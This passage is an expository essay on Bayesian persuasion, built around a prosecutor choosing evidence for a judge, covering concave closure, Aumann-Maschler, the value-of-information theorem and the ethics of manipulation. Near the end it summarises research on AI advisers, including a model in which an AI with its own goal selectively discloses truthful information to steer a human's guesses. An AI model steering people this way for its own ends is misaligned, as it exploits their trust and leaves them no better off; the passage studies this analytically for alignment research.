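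The highest line he can draw joins (0, 0) to the corner of the step at (0.5, 1). Its height is 2μ, where μ is the belief in guilt, so it reaches 0.6 at the prior of 0.3. This line and the flat top of the step beyond 0.5 form the concave closure, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff curve, like a string stretched tight over the graph. The closure's height at the prior is the most the sender can obtain, and the nearest points on either side of the prior where it touches the payoff curve are the beliefs he should produce.

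The same drawing covers every prior at once. The table gives convictions per 100 defendants.

| Guilty defendants | No evidence | Perfect test | Best investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 45 | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

In the last row, the judge would convict everyone without hearing anything, so the prosecutor's best investigation is none at all.

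### When the sender gains

A sender gains from choosing the evidence exactly when the concave closure is higher than his payoff curve at the prior. Nobody can graph this comparison when there are more than three states, but Kamenica and Gentzkow give a test that doesn't need a graph.

Evidence can help the sender only if there is some belief at which he would rather have the receiver act on that belief than take her default action. If there is, he gains whenever her default action is better for her, by some margin, than every alternative. The margin lets him make her slightly more doubtful without changing what she does. He can then balance those small drops in belief against an occasional large rise. The judge at 0.30 is in this position, because she acquits at 0.30 and would also acquit at 0.20 or at 0.

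If the receiver has a finite number of actions, such a margin exists at almost every prior. The gain can still be tiny when she has very many actions.

A sender may be unable to gain from persuasion if the receiver adjusts her action smoothly to what she learns. Suppose the judge set a fine between 0 and 1 equal to the probability she assigned to guilt. A prosecutor who wanted the largest average fine would get 0.30 whatever he did, because the average fine would equal the average probability she assigned to guilt.

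If his payoff were the square of the fine, the payoff curve would be convex, bending upward, and every line joining two points on it would lie above it. He would do best by disclosing everything, because that spreads her beliefs as far apart as possible. A perfect test would give him 0.30 on average, against 0.09 with no evidence. If his payoff were the square root of the fine, the curve would be concave, bending downward, and he would do best by disclosing nothing. He would get about 0.55 with no evidence, against 0.30 on average from a perfect test.

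### Certain when she refuses, undecided when she agrees

Whenever the judge acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent, because the prosecutor's best test matches every guilty defendant. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this holds generally. If one action is worst for the sender in every state, a receiver who takes it under the sender's best policy is certain that it is right for her.

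When she convicts, however, her belief is exactly at her threshold, so the prosecutor needs to know that threshold precisely. If it were 0.51, this test would get him no convictions. In general, under a mild condition on the sender's preferences, the best policy leaves a receiver who is still uncertain of the state indifferent between two actions.

A seller who designs a product trial faces a similar problem. Suppose a car's value to a customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she can get 0.7 by spending her money elsewhere. With no information she expects 0.5 and doesn't buy. If a long test drive revealed the exact value, 30 customers in 100 would buy. The dealer does better with a short drive that reveals only whether the value is above 0.4. Customers who learn that the value is above 0.4 expect 0.7, which is just enough for them to buy, so 60 in 100 do. The others learn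 that the car is wrong for them. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might tell certain kinds of buyer not to buy, because this makes him more credible to the rest.

The car example also shows a limit of the drawing. With so many possible values, a plot of the dealer's sales against the customer's expected value alone correctly shows whether a sender can gain, but gives only an upper limit on how much. The closure of that curve has a height of 0.5/0.7 at the prior, or about 71 sales in 100. To reach it, the dealer would need every customer who walks away to value the car at exactly 0, and there aren't enough such customers.

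### A lobbyist who funds everything or nothing

Kamenica and Gentzkow also apply the method to a lobbying group that decides which study to fund. They cite an estimate that drug companies spend over $14 billion a year on clinical trials of their own products.

A politician sets a policy a between 0 and 1, such as the level of a subsidy. Her loss is (a − ω)², where ω is the socially best level, so she sets a equal to her expected value of ω. A lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, and his loss is the squared distance between the policy and this ideal. Here ω*, which is greater than 1, is the level that best serves his own interests, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight he puts on the socially best level. She can see what study he commissions, and he can't falsify the findings.

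Let m be her estimate once she has seen the study. If one multiplies out the square, the lobbyist's expected payoff is

(2α − 1) × m² + terms whose average is the same for every study

Those terms drop out of his decision because Bayes plausibility fixes their average. A more informative study spreads out her estimates, which raises the average of m². He therefore wants a study that reveals everything if α is above 1/2 and no study if it is below 1/2, and he is indifferent if it is exactly 1/2.

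To see why, suppose the best subsidy is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and ω* is 2. When α is 0.25, the lobbyist wants nearly the same subsidy in both cases, 1.55 or 1.70. The politician chooses 0.2 or 0.8 if she is informed and 0.5 if she isn't. Because his loss is the square of the gap between her choice and the subsidy he wants, the variation in her choice raises his average loss from 1.27 with no disclosure to 1.32 with full disclosure. When α is 0.75, he wants 0.65 or 1.10, so he benefits if her choice responds to the facts, and full disclosure cuts his average loss from 0.19 to 0.15.

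The size of ω* does not affect the lobbyist's choice of study. A more extreme ω* makes him unhappier with every outcome, but no study can change that part of his loss. The military adviser in the previous section resembles a lobbyist with α equal to 1, because his ideal spending is always the true level plus a fixed amount b. If he could commit, he would reveal everything at any b, even above 1/4, where his cheap talk conveys nothing.

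In this example the lobbyist never wants a slanted study. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that puzzling, because studies funded by an industry often seem to favor it. They suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs differ from those in the example. A small difference in payoffs would be enough. If the politician must approve or reject a product instead of choosing a point on a scale, the politician has a threshold like the judge's, and a lobbyist who only wants approval does best with a slanted study.

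### Forerunners

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had worked out the geometry more than forty years earlier. Forges's *Games with incomplete information* (2019) recounts that they wrote a series of reports for the US Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. A main concern was that US forces would reveal their information by using it. Forges's *Fifty six years of cheap talk* adds that the reports were confidential and came out as a book only in 1995.

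Aumann and Maschler studied two opponents who play the same game repeatedly when only one knows which game it is. In *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, Renault (2018) gives an example with two equally likely states, A and B. In each round, the informed player chooses Top or Bottom, his opponent chooses Left, Middle or Right, and she pays him the amount in the table.

| State | Left | Middle | Right |
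|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 if Top, −2 if Bottom |
| B | 0 | 4 | −2 if Top, 2 if Bottom |

If his choices reveal the state, she plays Middle in A and Left in B and loses nothing. If he ignores what he knows, she plays Right and again loses nothing on average. He does better by revealing part of his information. He picks Top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, then repeats his pick forever. After seeing Top, she thinks A is 75 percent likely. On average she now loses 1 with Middle, 1 with Right and 3 with Left, so he earns 1 a round. By symmetry he also earns 1 after Bottom. Aumann and Maschler proved that the most he can secure in the long run is the concave closure of what he could secure while revealing nothing.

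Kamenica and Gentzkow credit Aumann and Maschler and call the two problems mathematically analogous. In the repeated game, payoffs from early moves don't affect the long-run average, so the informed player can use those moves purely to send messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow add that Aumann and Maschler's equilibrium concept implicitly allows for commitment, but Forges disagrees. The informed player already knows the state and chooses each move himself, so he must never have a reason to depart from his plan, whereas the prosecutor chooses his test before anyone knows the result and makes no choices after that. According to Forges, the resemblance covers only the very first part of Aumann and Maschler's work, and the harder step was to prove that the informed player can't get a higher payoff.

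Brocas and Carrillo (2007), in *Influence through ignorance*, came closer to the prosecutor's situation. In their model, a leader, such as the chair of a hiring committee, can only decide when a group stops gathering evidence, and everyone sees each piece of evidence when he does. If the prosecutor worked this way, with many small pieces of evidence, he would stop as soon as the judge's belief in guilt reached 0.5, and otherwise continue until she was almost sure of innocence. Her belief starts at 0.30 and moves up or down with no tendency either way, so it reaches 0.5 before 0 with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent.

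*A Theory of Influence*, a 2005 draft by Brocas and Carrillo, gives a formula for the chance that the decision-maker takes the leader's favored action when it is wrong for her. With prior p and threshold q, the chance is p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q, which is 3/7 with the judge's numbers. The stopping rule therefore convicts the same share of the innocent as the best test. The leader doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance, because he never has private information to report and never wants to stop at any other point. Brocas and Carrillo contrast him with someone who withholds what he knows. Other people can draw conclusions from a refusal to share information, but not from a decision to stop looking for it. Their model has two states and one kind of evidence, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow allow any number of states and any policy.

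In *Optimal Information Disclosure*, Rayo and Segal (2010) consider a sender with many things to offer, such as an internet platform with advertisements. Some ads earn the platform more per click, and others are more relevant to users. Suppose the platform shows two ads 50 times each, and users click with a probability equal to the relevance they expect. One ad earns $1 a click and has a relevance of 0.2, and the other earns $0.20 a click and has a relevance of 1. If users can tell the ads apart, they click 10 times on the first and 50 times on the second, and the platform earns $20. If the platform makes the ads look alike, users expect a relevance of 0.6 from both and click 30 times on each, and the platform earns $36.

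Users click 60 times in either case. Rayo and Segal observe that the platform can't systematically fool rational users, but it can get them to accept the profitable ad (the "switch") by mixing it with the relevant one (the "bait"). They assume the platform keeps to its policy because it would lose its reputation and future profits if it overstated relevance.

### Talk, disclosure and commitment compared

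The three ways of informing the judge about the same 100 defendants lead to very different numbers of convictions.

| What the prosecutor can do | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say anything he likes (cheap talk) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show or withhold a conclusive file (disclosure) | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Choose a test and report its result (commitment) | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Disclosure and commitment differ mainly in what the prosecutor finds out. A prosecutor with conclusive files knows who is innocent, and the judge can infer it from his silence. With the blood-group test, nobody knows which 30 of the 60 matching defendants are innocent, so the judge has nothing to infer.

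The value of cheap talk can also be read off a graph. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a sender who wants the same thing in every state can obtain the height of the quasiconcave envelope, the lowest curve on or above his payoff curve that never falls and then rises again. Cheap talk can therefore raise his payoff only where the curve dips between higher points. The prosecutor's step has no dip, so the envelope is the step itself and its height at 0.3 is 0. The think tank from the previous section gets nothing when the lawmaker is unsure which reform is good and something when she is fairly sure of either, so its payoff curve has a dip that cheap talk can fill.

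Mediation can give the sender a payoff between those from cheap talk and commitment. Forges describes an example by Salamanca in which a sender's expected payoff is 0 with no communication, 2 with cheap talk and 2.8 with commitment. It is 2.5 if he reports to an honest mediator, who then gives the receiver a recommendation that depends partly on chance.

No way of communicating could have given him more than 2.8. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for a very broad class of games, in which the sender privately learns something about the state and then picks a message that may reduce his payoff. If no message reduces it, the game is cheap talk. If false messages reduce it infinitely and true ones not at all, the game is disclosure. The class also includes games in which lies reduce the payoff more the further they are from the truth, and Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers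 prove their ability by taking courses that others would find too burdensome.

The proof starts with any equilibrium of any such game, in which the receiver takes each action with some frequency in each state. A sender with commitment can announce a policy that recommends those actions with the same frequencies. The receiver is willing to follow each recommendation because the action was already her best choice after every message that led to it. The sender therefore does at least as well as in the original game and avoids any message costs. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) states the same bound and builds on it to study when commitment makes a sender strictly better off.

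The prosecutor can't get this judge to convict more than 60 people on average, whatever he knows, says or hides, as long as they share a prior and she reasons correctly. A naive judge might convict more. Suppose the prosecutor ran the 80 percent test three times on every defendant, with independent errors, and showed her one positive result whenever he had any. Nearly all of the guilty and about 34 of the innocent would have at least one positive result. She would assume that each of those defendants had been tested only once, put the probability of guilt at 0.63, and convict about 64 people.

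## What the persuaded person gains and loses

The prosecutor's best investigation wins him 60 convictions, but the judge gets no more verdicts right than she would with no evidence. She convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones.

| Evidence | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Prosecutor's best investigation | 0 | 30 | 70 |
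| Test right 80% of the time | 6 | 14 | 80 |
| Perfect test | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The judge would acquit the 40 defendants with an "innocent" result even without the report. Half of the 60 with a "guilty" result are guilty, so she is right about 30 of them whether she convicts or acquits. She would do just as well if she ignored the report and acquitted everyone, so only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence.

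A stricter judge gains nothing either. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, her threshold is 0.9 and the prosecutor can get about 33 convictions, including 3.3 of innocent people. Those mistakes do exactly as much harm as acquitting 30 guilty people (9 × 3.3 ≈ 30). The car buyer also gains nothing from the dealer's short test drive, because the customers who buy expect 0.7 from the car, which they could have had elsewhere. A long drive would have raised the average customer's payoff from 0.7 to 0.745.

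Senders don't always capture all the benefit of persuasion. A lobbyist who gives the socially best policy more than half the weight in his preferences reveals all he can, and the politician then sets the right policy every time.

### Why free evidence can't hurt a lone judge

A theorem guarantees that the judge is no worse off than if she had stayed ignorant. Torsell (2024) traces its history in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximizes expected payoff never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Leonard Savage had proved a version in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s without publishing it. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

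The proof can be done by counting. Of the 38 defendants who test positive on the 80 percent test, the judge would be right about 24 if she convicted them all and 14 if she acquitted them all. Of the 62 who test negative, she would be right about 6 or 56. If she picks the better verdict for each group, she gets 24 + 56 = 80 right. If she has to pick one verdict for everybody, she gets 24 + 6 = 30 or 14 + 56 = 70. Taking the larger number in each group can never give a smaller total than taking the same column in both. In symbols:

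Σₛ maxₐ g(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ g(s, a)

Here g(s, a) is her payoff from action a in the cases where message s arrives, weighted by how often those cases occur. She chooses after seeing the message on the left side and before seeing it on the right. The two sides are equal if one action is among the best after every message, as acquitting is under the prosecutor's investigation.

The inequality holds whatever the sender's motives, because the judge needs to know only how often each message occurs in each state. Even a sender who wanted her to fail could not lower her expected score below 70 if he had to follow a policy she knew.

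Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, draws the theorem as a graph that works like the prosecutor's concave closure turned upside down. The judge's expected score is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is her belief in guilt, so the graph is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. A straight line between two points on a V never runs below it. For the 80 percent test, the line joins the left arm at 0.10 to the right arm at 0.63 and passes above the V at her prior, so the test raises her expected score. For the prosecutor's test, the line joins the points at 0 and 0.5, which are both on the left arm, so it runs along the arm and she gains nothing.

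David Blackwell extended the result in 1951 to comparisons between two information policies. He showed that one policy is at least as good as another for every receiver, whatever her payoffs, exactly when adding noise to the first can produce the second. Randomly relabeling 3/7 of the DNA test's "innocent" results as "guilty" produces the prosecutor's blood-group test, so no judge could prefer the blood-group test to the DNA test.

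The blood-group test and the 80 percent test cannot be ranked in this way. The judge in the example prefers the 80 percent test, but a judge who thought freeing a guilty person was nine times as bad as convicting an innocent one would prefer the blood-group test, because her verdicts would then cause 30 units of harm instead of 68.

### When the judge is mistaken

The theorem is about averages, so true evidence can lead to a worse result in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so she plans to stay in. She then asks whether it is raining and correctly learns that it isn't. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so she goes, but it is windy and she gets 6. She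 would have done better not to ask, although asking raised her expected payoff from 8 to about 9.3.

Those averages use her own prior, and if it is wrong, she may lose on average too. Suppose the judge believes that 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty, but only 10 are. The blood-group test matches those 10 and about 39 of the innocent. She convicts all 49 and gets about 61 verdicts right, whereas with no evidence she would have acquitted everyone and gotten 90 right. If 40 were guilty, the same test would help her, raising the number of correct verdicts from 60 to about 74. Because the prosecutor's test leaves her no margin, it harms her whenever she overestimates guilt.

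A mistake about the information policy can do similar damage. The naive judge who saw one positive result from up to three tests convicted about 64 people. She got about 66 verdicts right, four fewer than with no evidence, although every result she saw was genuine.

One of Pettigrew's examples, retold with a sender, is harsher still. A number from 1 to 4 is chosen at random. The receiver may bet on odd or even, winning 4 if she is right and losing 6 if she is wrong, or decline to bet. With no information, she declines. The sender then truthfully rules out one number: 3 if the number is 1, 4 if it is 2, 1 if it is 3, and 2 if it is 4. Suppose the number is 1. She hears "not 3", crosses out 3, sees that two of the three remaining numbers are even, and bets on even. She loses 6, as she would whichever number was chosen. If she knew the sender's rule and used it, she could work out the number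 every time.

In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das argues that a rational person can face biased inquiries like this. Many philosophers find it plausible that evidence can establish facts about the outside world and that people should update on exactly what their evidence is. Together, these two views allow cases in which free evidence is not worth having.

The receiver must also trust herself to read the evidence correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth points out that Good's proof assumes she is certain she will update by Bayes' rule, and argues that nobody should be certain of that. With the 60 percent test, a judge who reads the results correctly acquits everyone and gets 70 verdicts right, while one who confuses the test's accuracy with the probability of guilt convicts all 46 defendants who test positive and gets only 60 right. If she thinks there is any chance she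 will make that mistake, she should refuse to see the results, because reading them correctly would gain her nothing.

### People who bear the verdict

The investigation leaves innocent defendants much worse off, because each now has a 3/7 chance of conviction instead of none. The theorem's guarantee applies only to the judge's score, which counts a wrongful conviction as no worse than a wrongful acquittal.

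For an observer who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, giving this judge the prosecutor's evidence raises the harm from 30 to 270. He would want to keep the evidence from her, even though he shares her prior and she reasons correctly. Neth, citing a later paper by Good, notes that the argument for free information fails when one person decides whether someone else should learn more.

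### When other players react

Good's proof also assumes that each action has the same payoff whether or not the receiver has looked at the evidence. This assumption fails if other people change their behavior because of what she knows or what they learn themselves. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study such cases with a defender, an attacker and an AI adviser that has more information than either and aims to help the defender.

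In one game, a defender and another player each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1. They split it if they pick the same place, even if it is the wrong one; otherwise the finder keeps it. With no information, each gets 1/2 on average. If only the defender learns where the treasure is, she gets 3/4 on average. If the AI announces the location publicly, both players go there and she gets 1/2 again.

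Public information can still help her if the AI chooses carefully what to reveal. Another game has four equally likely states. In states A and B, only the defender's choice affects the result, and in C and D, only the attacker's does. That player wins 1 by choosing correctly, but the correct choice in A is wrong in B, and the same holds for C and D.

| State | Who is in control | Defender's payoff with no information | With full disclosure | If the AI reveals only A and B |
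|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | defender | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| C or D | attacker | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Full disclosure helps each player equally, so the defender gains nothing overall. Partial disclosure gives her the facts she can use and leaves the attacker guessing between C and D.

In games where one side's gain is not always the other's loss, a well-meaning adviser can make the defender worse off just by being present. Suppose the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an adviser, he launches a minor attack, which leaves her with a payoff of 2. If an AI can prove she is strong, it does so when she is, the attacker stays away, and she gets 3. When she is weak, the AI is silent. The attacker takes silence to mean weakness, as Milgrom's buyers did, and launches a major attack that leaves her with −10. Her average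 payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

Private advice can also hurt the person who receives it. In another example, the AI tells only the defender the state, which lets her safely make a guess she would otherwise have declined. The attacker expects this and changes his move, and her payoff falls from 3 to 2.

In both examples the AI could restore her original payoff by committing in advance to say nothing. Commitment would protect the person receiving the advice here, whereas it let the prosecutor take all the benefit from the judge.

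Mattsson and colleagues' main theorem concerns advice about strategy instead of facts. They consider zero-sum games in which finding the best strategy takes a lot of computation. In almost all such games, anyone who has the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is thought to be easier than finding it from scratch. An AI that publicly gives the defender enough help to play every such game perfectly therefore gives the same help to any attacker who can solve those equations and can compute at least as well as the defender.

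### A human, an AI and a string of bits

With one sender and one receiver, the value-of-information theorem puts a lower bound on the receiver's payoff. Yachbes and Tardos (2026) look for an upper bound in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. In their model, an AI sees a string of n bits that a human has to guess. She scores a point for each bit she gets right. The AI scores a point for each bit she guesses to be 1, whether or not she is right. The AI commits to a policy for what to tell her, and she knows that policy.

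With a single bit, this is the courtroom example, where 1 means guilty and 0 means innocent. If there are many independent bits, the AI can treat each as a separate trial. Yachbes and Tardos prove that in that case, the persuaded person gains nothing under any policy that is best for the AI.

The receiver can gain when the bits are related, because a message that makes her unsure about one bit may settle another. In the paper's six-bit example, she thinks five of the bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the other is 0 with probability 0.6, so she expects 3.1 correct guesses without help. One of the AI's messages tells her that the string is either 100101 or 100110. She guesses 100111, which suits the AI's goal because it contains four 1s, and she gets five bits right either way. Under this policy the AI averages 5 points, the most it can get, and she averages 3.9 correct guesses, about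 1.26 times (39/31) what she expects without help.

Yachbes and Tardos prove that the ratio can never exceed 3/2, using two facts about the scores.

The AI's score limits the receiver's. If a bit is 0, they can earn at most one point from it between them, because she is right only if she guesses 0, which earns the AI nothing. If the bit is 1, they can earn at most two. Their combined expected score therefore can't exceed the number of bits, n, plus the expected number of 1s, so the more the AI scores, the lower the limit on her score.

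Second, the AI can always get a fairly high score by drawing another string at random from her prior and showing her both strings without saying which is real. She considers them equally likely, so she is willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. If a single bit is 1 with probability 0.3, she guesses 1 for that bit with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The AI's best policy must do at least as well.

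Together, these two facts mean that she can close at most half the gap between her score without the AI and a perfect score. Since she gets at least half the bits right on her own, her score can rise by at most 50 percent.

She may gain less than this limit, or nothing at all. The calculation assumes that when several policies are equally good for the AI, it uses the one she would like best. The gain shrinks as the bits become closer to independent. If every string is at least 95 percent as likely as it would be under independence, she gains at most 5 correct guesses per 100 bits. Yachbes and Tardos leave open the exact value of the true maximum, which lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

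### Is it manipulation?

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe their sender as trying to manipulate the receiver's action. But philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, and the judge responds only to evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys several definitions of manipulation, some of which require the influence to bypass the target's reasoning. The prosecutor's method depends on the judge's reasoning, since the judge convicts only because she calculates correctly.

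Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, and Radim Bělohrad argues that hiding the influencer's intention is enough. Under either definition, a prosecutor does not manipulate a judge who knows the test, its result and the prosecutor's motive.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a closer case. Anna is defending abortion rights to Bob, and she leaves out some true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him. Anna uses only true premises and believes her conclusion, but Breakey still calls this rational manipulation and holds that it wrongs Bob by disrespecting his autonomy.

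The omission counts as rational manipulation only if Bob has no compelling reason to expect it. It also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it works only as long as Bob doesn't know about it. The prosecutor's investigation passes that test, because it works even when the judge knows everything about it. The prosecutor also withholds nothing he knows, because nobody ran the DNA test.

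Even a sender who is open about trying to persuade may be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, though both are hard to miss. It also raises the worry that choosing which true information to present could itself be manipulative, as when nutrition labels lead shoppers to think about health instead of taste.

The prosecutor could reply that somebody has to choose a test. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, make a similar point. The encyclopedia answers it with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car but isn't therefore entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The comparison is imperfect because a blood match gives the judge a reason to suspect the defendant, and a shove doesn't work by giving reasons.

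Breakey cautions that making an argument can be wrong even if it falls outside the definition of rational manipulation, perhaps for the same reasons. One of those reasons is consent, since people naturally want to decide on all the evidence they would consider relevant. The judge would have ordered the DNA test if the choice had been hers. She can fairly complain about the prosecutor's control of the investigation, although he has not deceived her.

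The charge of manipulation is stronger when the receiver doesn't know the policy. Breakey accepts that people expect salespeople and politicians to present one side, but sees a danger where expectations are unclear and a persuader poses as an honest broker. Mitchell and a co-author argue that even rational persuasion can be wrongful, and that this happens especially easily online. A shopper who mistakes a store's hand-picked reviews for a fair sample is in Bob's position. Good's theorem no longer protects her, so reading the reviews can leave her worse off than reading none.

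## 2011–2025: what the sender must know about the receiver

A sender can also be mistaken about the receiver. The prosecutor orders a test that matches 3/7 of the innocent because he knows that the judge's prior is 0.30 and her threshold is 0.5. In the 2011 model he knows both numbers exactly, without having to learn them. Researchers later studied how well he can do without knowing them and how he might learn them.

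### A mistake about her prior

Suppose only 20 of the 100 defendants are guilty. The judge knows this, but the prosecutor thinks there are 30 and orders his usual test. It matches the 20 guilty defendants and about 34 of the 80 innocent ones, so the judge's belief in guilt after a match is 20/54, or 0.37, and she acquits everyone. If he had known her prior, he would have ordered a test that matched only a quarter of the innocent defendants, and she would have convicted 40 people.

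The table shows how the same test does when the judge's prior is correct but the prosecutor always assumes 0.30.

| Judge's prior | Her belief after a match | Convictions | Convictions if he had known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.29 | 0.49 | 0 | 58 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.40 | 0.61 | 66 | 80 |

If the judge is even slightly more skeptical than the prosecutor thinks, he wins no convictions. If she is less skeptical, he only misses some convictions he could have won. He can protect himself by leaving a small margin, which loses him few convictions. At a prior of 0.30, a test that matches 2/5 of the innocent instead of 3/7 convicts 58 of 100 defendants instead of 60, and it still persuades any judge whose prior is at least 0.286.

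### When the two sides openly disagree

In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a sender who knows that the receiver's prior differs from his own. They assume that both sides know each other's priors, that neither rules out any state, and that both agree on the chance of each test result in each state.

Under these assumptions, one side's posterior can be calculated from the other's without knowing which test produced it. With two states, this is easiest to see in odds. Suppose the prosecutor thinks 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge thinks 20 are. His odds of guilt are 3 to 7 and hers are 1 to 4, which is 7/12 of his. Any test result multiplies both odds by the same factor, so hers are always 7/12 of his. To bring her to even odds, he needs a result that raises his odds to 12 to 7, a belief of about 0.63. A match does this if the test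 matches all of the guilty and a quarter of the innocent. He expects this test to produce 47.5 convictions, and she expects 40.

Disagreement therefore gives the sender no new ways to move the receiver's beliefs. It changes how often he expects each test result, which can make evidence worth providing when it otherwise would not be. If a judge sets fines in proportion to her belief in guilt, no test can raise the average fine when she and the sender share a prior. Alonso and Câmara show that when their priors differ, a sender facing such a smooth response can usually gain.

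In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. Her effort equals the benefit she expects from it.

| Benefit of the project | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7, while the politician expects only 1.1. He therefore expects that a trial revealing the exact benefit would lower her average effort from 1.7 to 1.1. He can instead raise the average he expects by ordering a trial that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, her effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, she knows the benefit is either 1 or 2, thinks 2 much more likely, and raises her effort to 1.83. He thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the benefit isn't 1.5, so he expects an average effort of 1.8. She thinks the chance is only 60 percent and expects an average of 1.7,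 the same as without a trial.

Alonso and Câmara prove that when there are at least three states, such a gain exists for almost every pair of priors. The result requires that the receiver's action depend on her expected value of some quantity, and that the sender's payoff respond smoothly to that action. It holds even if the sender and receiver want exactly opposite things. It can fail with two states. For example, a prosecutor who wants high fines and thinks the judge already overestimates guilt expects every informative test to lower the judge's belief in guilt on average.

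The politician expects to gain because he relies on his own prior. If the bureaucrat's prior is accurate instead, the trial leaves average effort at 1.7 and he gains nothing. A sender who disagrees with the receiver can count on steering her this way only if he knows the odds better than she does.

Alonso and Câmara also describe a real trial of body cameras in some US police departments. The designers wanted legislators to approve a set of proposed rules. Every officer in the trial could watch the video before writing a report, a practice that critics said would influence the reports. The designers could have measured this effect at no extra cost by having some officers write their reports before watching, but they chose not to.

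### A threshold the prosecutor cannot see

Now suppose everyone agrees that 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty, but the court assigns the judge by lottery from a large pool. The judges' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the prosecutor doesn't know which judge he will get.

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their method still works if the sender averages his payoff over whatever he doesn't know about the receiver. Here, a judge who believes guilt is 40 percent likely convicts if her threshold is 0.4 or less, which is true of 40 percent of judges. The sender's chance of a conviction therefore equals the belief he produces, and his payoff curve is a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Since the judge's average belief must be 0.30, every information policy gives him 30 convictions on average.

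With no evidence, 30 percent of judges convict all 100 defendants and the rest convict nobody. With the blood-group test, half of the judges convict the 60 defendants who match. With a perfect test, every judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants. The average is 30 convictions per judge in all three cases, so the prosecutor has no reason to prefer a slanted test to a perfect one.

If he learns each judge's threshold t before choosing the test, he can win everything when t is 0.3 or less and a share of 0.3/t otherwise. Averaged over all thresholds, this comes to

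0.3 + ∫ (0.3/t) dt from 0.3 to 1 = 0.3 + 0.3 × ln(1/0.3) ≈ 0.66

The prosecutor averages 66 convictions instead of 30 when he knows one number about the judge, although the facts, the judges and their reasoning are the same.

Partial knowledge helps too. Suppose he can get a truthful answer to one yes-or-no question, whether her threshold is above 0.5. If it isn't, he gets 60 convictions with the blood-group test. If it is, his best option is a perfect test, which gets him 30, so his average is 45. With a second question that halves the range again, he gets all 100 convictions for thresholds up to 0.25, and 60, 40 and 30 in the three higher quarters of the range, for an average of 57.5.

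| Questions, each halving the range | Average convictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 61.5 |
| 4 | 63.9 |
| Exact threshold known | 66.1 |

The first two questions provide about three quarters of the possible gain but make some judges worse off. After one question, a judge with a threshold of 0.6 gets a perfect test, because the prosecutor cannot tell her from much stricter colleagues. After two, he knows her threshold is at most 0.75 and orders a test that matches 10 innocent people along with the 30 guilty.

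### Why he can't simply ask her

A judge has good reason not to answer such questions truthfully. Suppose half the judges have a threshold of 0.4 and half have 0.9. If the prosecutor could tell them apart, he would win 75 convictions from a lenient judge and 33 from a strict one, or about 54 on average.

But the test he would design for a lenient judge matches 45 innocent people and leaves her no better off than having no evidence. The test for a strict judge matches only about three. If he asked the lenient judges for their thresholds and designed the test around their answers, they would all say 0.9 to get the strict judge's test.

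*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) proves that the sender gains nothing by asking the receiver about herself if she has two actions, her payoffs are linear in the state, and what she privately knows about herself is independent of the state. Under these conditions, a single test shown to every receiver works as well as any scheme that gives her different information depending on what she reports.

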